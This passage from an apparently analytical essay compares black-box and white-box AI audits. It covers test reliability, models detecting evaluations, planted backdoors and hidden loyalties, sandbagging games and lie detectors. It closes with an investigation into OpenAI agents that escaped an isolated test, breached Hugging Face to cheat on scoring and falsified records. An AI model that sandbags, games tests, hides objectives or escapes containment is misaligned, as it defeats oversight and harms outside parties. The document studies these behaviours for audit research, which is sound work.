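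In January 2020 the government decided that operators could keep using Huawei equipment, with the centre's work as one of the safeguards. In July it announced that they would have to remove it from their 5G networks by 2027. The stated reason was new American sanctions, not the defects that the centre had spent a decade documenting. The sanctions had changed which components Huawei could use, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could still give enough assurance about some of the new products.

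## What testing by queries alone can establish, and what looking inside can add

Neither the Huawei centre nor California's reviewers measured how much the source code added to what they could have found from outside. Part of the answer can be calculated, because probability limits what anyone can learn from a run of successful tests.

### How far a clean test record goes

Suppose a system fails on some fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester tries n inputs drawn at random from the same population. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, p could still be above zero. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

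(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, and about three million to support a claim of less than one in a million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-million claim would then need about 4.7 million tests. Even that rate may not be low enough, because a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would fail 100 times a day.

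Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered much stricter targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, such as those for aircraft controls, typically one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one copy of the system. Running ten copies at once, which Butler and Finelli thought was usually the most anyone could afford, would still take 34,000 years.

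They also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improving trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a target even stricter than one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Two versions would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than that.

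The voting method uses knowledge of how the system is built, but it still can't justify the one-in-a-billion figure. So looking inside a system doesn't necessarily justify a figure that testing can't. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims.

Butler and Finelli's calculations assume that a test takes as long as real operation, although they accepted that testers could measure a slow system much faster than it runs in practice. AI models are easier to test in this respect because an auditor can run thousands of conversations with a language model at once, so a million tests is mostly a question of cost. Something still has to judge the answers, usually another model. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

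### When the tests are unlike real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question do not meet this assumption, because a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest. The rule also applies only to the version tested, so if a developer updates the model every week, the auditor has to start testing again every week.

The tests must also resemble real use. In the engine controller example, three million tests with a working pressure sensor would not show what happens when the sensor breaks. AI test suites often consist of unusually difficult or provocative prompts, which are useful for finding faults but can't show how often ordinary users will encounter those faults.

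Attackers are a bigger problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose someone trains a model to give away passwords whenever a message contains a particular sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and three million ordinary conversations would almost certainly not include the right one. The auditor would be right to conclude that the model fails less than once in a million such conversations, but that rate doesn't apply to someone who knows the four words and can make the model fail every time.

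### When the system behaves differently under test

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case where this assumption failed. Their engine software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly, so the cars passed. On the road, it cut the controls back. Repeating the laboratory test would have made regulators more confident in the false conclusion that the cars were clean on the road.

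Researchers found that the cars polluted more on the road than in tests by fitting them with portable instruments and measuring the exhaust during driving. They did not need the source code to find this, but later analysis of the engine code was needed to explain how the software distinguished a test from ordinary driving. The case is therefore better evidence for realistic tests than for internal access.

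AI models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 for how reliably they rated test records as more test-like than real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked to, and don't show that models behave differently when they recognize one.

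Evidence is mixed on whether tests make models look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, which suggests that ordinary tests make such a model look too safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

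A week later, the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a different result for Anthropic's newest public model. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34 percent of attempts to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 percent to 53. The result comes from one artificial environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds up, findings about how older models respond to tests may not apply to newer ones.

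Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Access to a model's internals can help detect test awareness because models don't always put it into words, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos 5. For its successor, Mythos 5.2, the company had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of safety audits, and a judge score them. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. An auditor therefore knows that the test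 results may be biased, but not in which direction.

Researchers may be able to correct the bias as well as detect it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted the model's activations, it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An auditor who can only query the model could not make this adjustment. However, Hua and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it.

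### The 2024 argument for looking inside

The current demand for internal access largely goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of the leading models had been almost entirely black-box, as far as the public knew. Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

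1. A model can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to try them all, so an auditor with only queries has to guess which ones matter.
2. An auditor who can work with the weights can search for harmful inputs more effectively.
3. Studying the model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas a finite number of queries can't guarantee this without further assumptions.
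4. Further training can reveal dangerous abilities that the developer has suppressed.
5. Training data and development records can reveal risks that are hard to see in the finished model.
6. A rigorous audit therefore needs both white-box and outside-the-box access.

The case for *stronger tests* rests mostly on gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output. An auditor can use them to calculate how to alter each pixel of an image so that a classifier mislabels it, which works much better than random search. Gradients are harder to use with language models because a word can't change by a tiny amount, although researchers have found approximations.

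Casper and colleagues accept that some query-only attacks on language models, including handwritten prompts, compete with white-box ones. They argue that white-box searches are still useful because they find different faults, such as apparent gibberish that makes a model misbehave. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on openly available models, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. This shows that the method is powerful, but also that an auditor can sometimes use it without the weights of the model under review.

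An auditor can also attack a model's activations directly, without finding an input that would produce them. This makes some hidden faults easier to find. However, if no real input could produce those activations, users will never encounter the fault.

Casper and colleagues use flattery to illustrate *interpretation*. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. Queries can only supply examples. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict from them which group the user claimed to belong to. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no internal record of the user's politics and could hardly tailor its answers to them, which would be better evidence than any number of even-handed answers. In practice, the auditor would only know that one classifier had failed, and a better one might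 succeed. A success would not prove much either, because a model can register a user's politics without this affecting its answers.

*Fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training, is probably the clearest reason to give auditors access to weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. If a model refuses to give an auditor instructions for making a weapon, it may still have the knowledge to do so. Whether it has that knowledge matters if the weights might leak, or if the developer plans to publish them or let customers fine-tune the model. If none of these is likely, the model's behaviour with its refusals in place is more relevant.

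Auditors can examine *evidence about training* without access to the weights. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful content and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked. If auditors know that the people who rated a model's answers came from a narrow group, they can tell where to look for bias. If they have the developer's test results, they can run different tests instead of repeating those.

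| What the auditor wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Run standard tests or write attacks by hand | Queries |
| Use the model's word probabilities to improve an attack | Queries and those probabilities |
| Use gradients, alter activations, interpret internals or fine-tune | A way to run its own programs on the weights |
| Look for illegal or deliberately corrupted training data | The training data |
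| Find gaps in the developer's testing | Internal test results |
| Check whether a safety fix worked | Records of the fix, and ideally the weights from before and after |

Through a suitable connection to the developer's servers, an auditor could use every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list except copying the weights. An auditor can therefore ask for white-box access without asking for a copy of the model.

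The paper's premises support its more cautious conclusion, that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than queries alone, but they don't show that every rigorous audit needs both. Casper and colleagues describe such access as necessary but not sufficient, and "necessary" seems too strong for an audit that only measures how often a product gives wrong answers. Their other recommendation, that every audit report should state what access the auditor had, is easier to accept.

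### What inspection can't settle

White-box access has theoretical limits too, because no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do, even with the complete source code. If a checker could always predict whether a program will erase a disk, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

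This doesn't prevent engineers from proving useful facts about particular programs, including ones written to make such proofs easy. It also doesn't apply directly to a language model producing one word, because that calculation always finishes and the model accepts only a limited length of text. In principle, someone could try every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts just 20 fragments long. Once the model can also write and run its own programs, the difficulty of predicting arbitrary code applies again.

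In theory, a developer can also hide some behaviour so well that no practical inspection of the weights would find it.

The more immediate limit is that researchers understand only part of what happens inside a large model. In 2024, Casper and colleagues cited thorough explanations of how networks perform simple tasks but described extending this work to larger networks as an open challenge. Interpretability has since become useful enough for Anthropic to include it in safety audits. But the 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on the tools reading the activations correctly and the judge interpreting those readings correctly.

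*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, says that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but that both face significant challenges. It therefore recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. Finding nothing, whether by inspecting a model or by querying it, is reassuring only if the method usually finds such faults when they are present.

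### Where better queries may be enough

A sceptic can accept all the advantages of internal access and still think auditors should spend their effort on better tests. Google went further while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for the code that trains a model, but it doesn't apply to experiments on the weights.

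*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that queries test the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too optimistic if the model can recognise a test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how much better queries can get. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They counted how often the model misbehaved and compared this with how often it did so after release. The method deals with both main weaknesses of testing, because the conversations came from real use and the models suspected a test about as often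 as they did with real users.

For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts for this and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The method was good at predicting large changes. Among the behaviours covered by both the method and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the prompts. But on average its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, apparently mainly because the simulation didn't match the conditions in which the released model ran. They also expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about three of every 100,000 replies.

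An outside auditor would normally need the developer's records to make these forecasts. An auditor without them could use public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but still useful forecasts. For many audits, a sample of real conversations might therefore be more useful than the weights. Sharing the sample would also give the developer less reason to fear losing its model, though it would have to protect its users' privacy.

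The case for relying on queries alone is strongest when measuring how often something fairly common happens. An auditor can use queries to measure how often a medical chatbot gives wrong doses, or to check whether a hiring system scores men and women differently. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that more queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating unfairness, while internal access mattered more for detecting manipulated answers.

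Queries work much less well when only a secret phrase triggers the fault, when the model has suppressed abilities that someone could restore, or when its good behaviour may be a response to signs that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind won't solve these problems. An auditor would need to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or to inspect the weights or the training data.

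## Experiments that gave auditors different levels of access

Since 2025, researchers have tested the value of internal access by training a fault into a model and seeing which auditors find it. Unlike the government cases, these experiments have a known right answer. Researchers can also change an auditor's access while keeping the model the same.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth team could only send queries, and Goyal and colleagues note that it failed.

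Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into patterns that people can often interpret, can recover such an objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly did not work.

The game seems to support the case for internal access, but the fourth team, the only one without it, also had no training data. A team with the training data but not the weights might have succeeded too. The fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

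Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that access to the training data could have mattered a lot. They trained models to have a secret loyalty to one politician, then audited them using queries alone. None of their five questioning techniques detected the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best technique worked in only 17 percent of attempts. They also had another AI model rate random samples of the training conversations for anything worrying. It picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3 percent of the data, though its ratings became less reliable as that share fell.

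The planted conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts, so they were probably easier to notice than subtler ones would be. The results are evidence for outside-the-box access, but Lamerton and Roger didn't try any tools that read the model's internals, so the results don't show how much access to the weights would have added.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho varied three things an auditor might lack: access to the model, queries and computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. The probes with the least access received only the model's answer. Those with more access also received the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and those with still more received the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The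 researchers used the number of adjustable parameters in the probe to represent the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who has seen enough of them has little left to learn from the internals.

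The second task was to catch a developer giving false responses. The auditor sends the model an input, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only the answers scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The average with all of these was about 0.69, which is much better than chance but would still leave an auditor wrong quite often.

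Of the three tasks, this one is closest to the problem of developer statements, because the auditor is testing the developer's honesty. But the imaginary developer used a fairly simple deception. It supplied real internals from the wrong input rather than trying to fake the internals as well. Goyal and colleagues think faking several layers consistently would be harder than changing an answer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

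The third task, *lie detection*, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the model receives an instruction, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe uses the question and the reply to predict whether the reply is a lie.

| Conversations available for training the probe | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
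|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer did slightly better with 100 conversations than a probe with access to none did with 3,000. Nearly all the benefit of hidden-layer access came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. To detect lies, an auditor might therefore need only the activations from one layer, which a developer could supply without handing over the weights. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

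### Lies the detector had not met

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds of lies. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model was put under pressure and chose a different answer from its usual one. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

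On answers that models changed under pressure, scores for two of the models fell to about chance, and probes given hidden layers did somewhat worse than probes given only word probabilities. Training on more conversations often slightly lowered scores on unfamiliar lies. The probes had probably learned something specific to the lies in their training data, perhaps traces of the instruction to deceive. This is a serious problem for a real auditor, who doesn't know in advance what kind of lie a model might tell.

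Other researchers have also found that lie detectors generalise poorly. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five activation-reading probes tested did worse than chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset, by a statistically significant margin. Tools that don't read internals can have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise lies. On unfamiliar lies, the trained models barely beat models that were only instructed to look for lies, and larger models with only instructions often did better than the trained ones.

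Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so those results may not carry over to language models. The probes were simple, so the scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same access. But the charts that compare resources use the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't choose a run that way. A real auditor would also have trouble finding thousands of conversations already marked as honest or dishonest.

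### AuditBench and the success of better questions

AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a more open-ended test. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models rarely admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

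The agent could always chat with the model normally. Some of the extra tools also let it write the start of the model's reply for the model to finish, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format. In some runs, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts for these techniques and returned all the results.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
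|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools therefore needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models that best resisted questioning. This is disappointing for internal access, because auditors would most want an alternative to questioning for those models.

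Results for individual cases were more mixed. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model showed only when discussing particular laws. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with the best querying tools.

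Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped with this model. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different companies. This approach worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

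Sheshadri and colleagues examined why useful evidence often failed to help. Models with altered activations confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Evidence that didn't come from internals could also fail to help. Summaries of 50 test conversations from a separate auditing program made the agent slightly worse, because it relied on them instead of exploring.

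The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best. A stronger agent might make better use of internal tools, but it would presumably also ask better questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of helper software could matter less as agents improve.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got similar results with three kinds of secret: a word, a coded instruction and the user's gender. On direct questions about the instruction or the gender, an AI auditor using the best querying techniques guessed the secret more than 90 percent of the time. Tools that read the models' internals also helped, but less. Almost nothing worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

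In both studies, "black-box" access includes more than most customers can do with a commercial model. For example, Cywiński and colleagues call having a model complete a user's message a non-standard form of access. An auditor could ask for this kind of access before asking for the weights. It reveals much less of the developer's property, and in AuditBench auditors found more with it than with techniques that need the weights.

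### Why the results clash

Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did much better with access to model internals, while AuditBench's agent did best without it. This is partly because their tasks differed. A lie-detecting probe had labelled examples and one yes-or-no question to answer, whereas the AuditBench agent first had to work out what to look for. Reading activations seems more useful for testing a suspicion than for forming one.

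The auditors without internals were also very different. In the lie-detection task, the probe was limited to conversations that someone else had already recorded, with no way to ask follow-up questions or write the start of the model's reply. The comparison between 0.90 and 0.92 therefore shows that access to internals can outperform a large set of transcripts, but not that it can outperform an auditor who is good at questioning the model.

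These studies share some authors, so they aren't fully independent. Samuel Marks, the first author of the four-team game, also worked on AuditBench and the study of secret knowledge. He and several of his AuditBench co-authors work at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to grant auditors access. That is a reason for other groups to repeat the work, although the four-team game gave the opposite impression.

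### Models that hid what they could do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a game about *sandbagging*, which means doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities, and a second team of three or four auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

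In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models concealing their abilities.

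The auditors would have done somewhat better if they had relied more on the probes, but they didn't trust them. They had some reason not to, since the probes also raised false alarms. One was for an honest model that used double negatives, a habit its makers had added to confuse detectors. The auditors had internal access but no good way to tell which of its results to believe.

In the second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct example sharply improved its scores, which led the auditors to identify it as a concealing model. They also became less suspicious of one honest model, but dropped their correct suspicion of the other concealing model. Their total rose only from one of five to two of five.

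Later analysis suggested that the auditors would probably have caught the second concealing model if they had found time to train it on the right task. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full abilities of both concealing models. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

This may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, not whether it was hiding the ability. The game therefore gives good support to one part of Casper and colleagues' argument, that auditors need to be able to fine-tune a model. It gives less support for giving them access to activations.

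The better results in the second phase may not be due to access alone. The auditors examined the same five models throughout, so by then they also had more time and experience. But they spent twice as long on the first phase as on the second, with little success, so more hours of the same work would probably not have helped as much as training did. The game involved only one team and five models, too few to reliably estimate a success rate for either kind of access.

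### When querying is enough

For some models, an auditor who can query freely may gain almost nothing from the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict which simulated patients would die within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. For one network, they made the records understate deaths among women farmers over 65 so that it would learn to underestimate their risk.

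Liu and Yang then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find any group whose predicted risk looked wrong. With a calculation tool, the model identified the right group in all three runs where it had the network's weights and in all three where it could only request predictions. It raised one false alarm on a sound network, in a run with the weights. When Liu and Yang put the weights in the prompt but took away the calculation tool, the model found the group in two of three runs.

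Liu and Yang cite a rival experiment by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which an AI model did better by reading a small network's weights than by querying it. But the model that queried the network had no calculation tool and could make only a limited number of queries. The two results are compatible if an auditor with enough queries and computing power can make up for not seeing the weights, at least in networks this small.

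For their follow-up, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang used models trained on records of real stroke patients. They report that Astra found the planted error in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. Access to the weights added little for the two networks where they tried it.

However, Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A simple program found all 24 planted errors without failing the test, but it had been designed with those types of error in mind. An auditor who received Astra's list would still have to sort the serious problems from the trivial ones, although the planted error was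 nearly always at the top.

These networks are far easier to query than a language model. The stroke models took 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and an auditor can vary each one and watch the prediction change. None of them had a secret phrase that changed its behaviour. Liu and Yang's results suggest that a company selling a risk calculator to a hospital could reasonably keep its weights private, but they provide little evidence about whether an auditor could do without a chatbot's weights.

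In all the experiments, the value of access depended on the question the auditor was trying to answer. An auditor can therefore justify a request for access more easily if it says which fault it is looking for. A rule that gives every auditor the same access would give some more than they need and others too little.

### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these auditors were looking for planted faults, which may have made their job easier. Training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of it and often leaves traces that tools can detect. In an early version of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word until the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. A fault that developed gradually over long training might be spread more widely through the model.

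Planted faults also tend to be large and distinct. The one error Astra missed in the stroke models was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Real auditors don't know how many faults they are looking for, and a fault might be a slight tendency that nobody has named.

In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones. The team that prepared the sandbagging models was trying to beat the auditors and had studied their methods, whereas no such team is behind an accidental fault. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided on its own to do badly on a test might reason about this in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it.

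Some planted faults may be poor imitations of real ones. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it. In that case it isn't lying, and a lie detector that finds nothing is working correctly. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of specially trained models and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether or not they favoured internal tools.

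There is less evidence about faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that language models had developed by themselves. They edited the prompts to see what changed each behaviour, and asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study tested how well agents could explain behaviours that somebody had already noticed, so internals might still help an auditor notice one. But it gives no sign that internal tools do better on natural behaviours than on AuditBench's planted ones.

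## What evaluators working inside AI companies received and could not check

Unlike the auditors in those experiments, evaluators who work inside AI companies have no planted fault to find and no answer key. Several have published accounts of what the companies gave them. The most detailed account concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, set up a message board inside a system that supplied them with software. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to cheat on the test.

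OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced the incident two days later. It then let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms of access as carefully as their findings. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

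- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed

METR had already published a proposal for what such an investigation should ask. Six of the seven questions resemble items in that proposal, and OpenAI requested the other. Three of METR's proposed topics were deferred: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

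OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators' seven questions were about the agents, not the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. None of the seven questions covered that decision, although it fell within the investigation's dates.

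The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They could not retrieve data from the company's systems themselves, so OpenAI's staff supplied the datasets they asked for. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The evaluators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that the company had deactivated and quarantined the model. The other 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

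Without the internal model, the investigators could not rerun the test with changes, such as giving the agents only solvable tasks. That would have helped with the question about the test's design, because many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. But the model would have been little use for most of the seven questions, because the investigators wanted to know what had happened in July and a new run would have produced new events. They needed records, which are a form of outside-the-box access, and people who could explain those records.

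### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The most important records were transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. Most were very long, often millions of tokens. The investigators also had entries from the message board, where agents had posted files in pieces, so one file could take up hundreds of entries.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | State of the investigation |
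|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | Main types of message identified, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | 1.2 million | Most messages traceable to the agents that wrote and read them |

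OpenAI told the investigators that it had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find the agents that broke in, but it probably gave an unrepresentative picture of what the agents did the rest of the time.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for a much broader set of records. They said they would otherwise continue with the records they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them continue, saying that reconstructing the complete records would take substantial extra time. During the second visit, the investigators' analysis suggested that the 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, put the share at about 30 percent, and collected more.

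The new set had 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI found them with a text search for the message board's address, much as the investigators had suggested. Anyone can tell what such a search includes and leaves out, which is harder with a search for "signs of intrusion".

Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding of the events, and of what the agents were collectively trying to do, "shifted greatly" on this last visit. A name that kept appearing on the message board had looked like a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it turned out to belong to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators also pieced together the large projects for deceiving the test's scoring system, saw how the attack had grown out of them, and learned that agents had falsified a few of the records.

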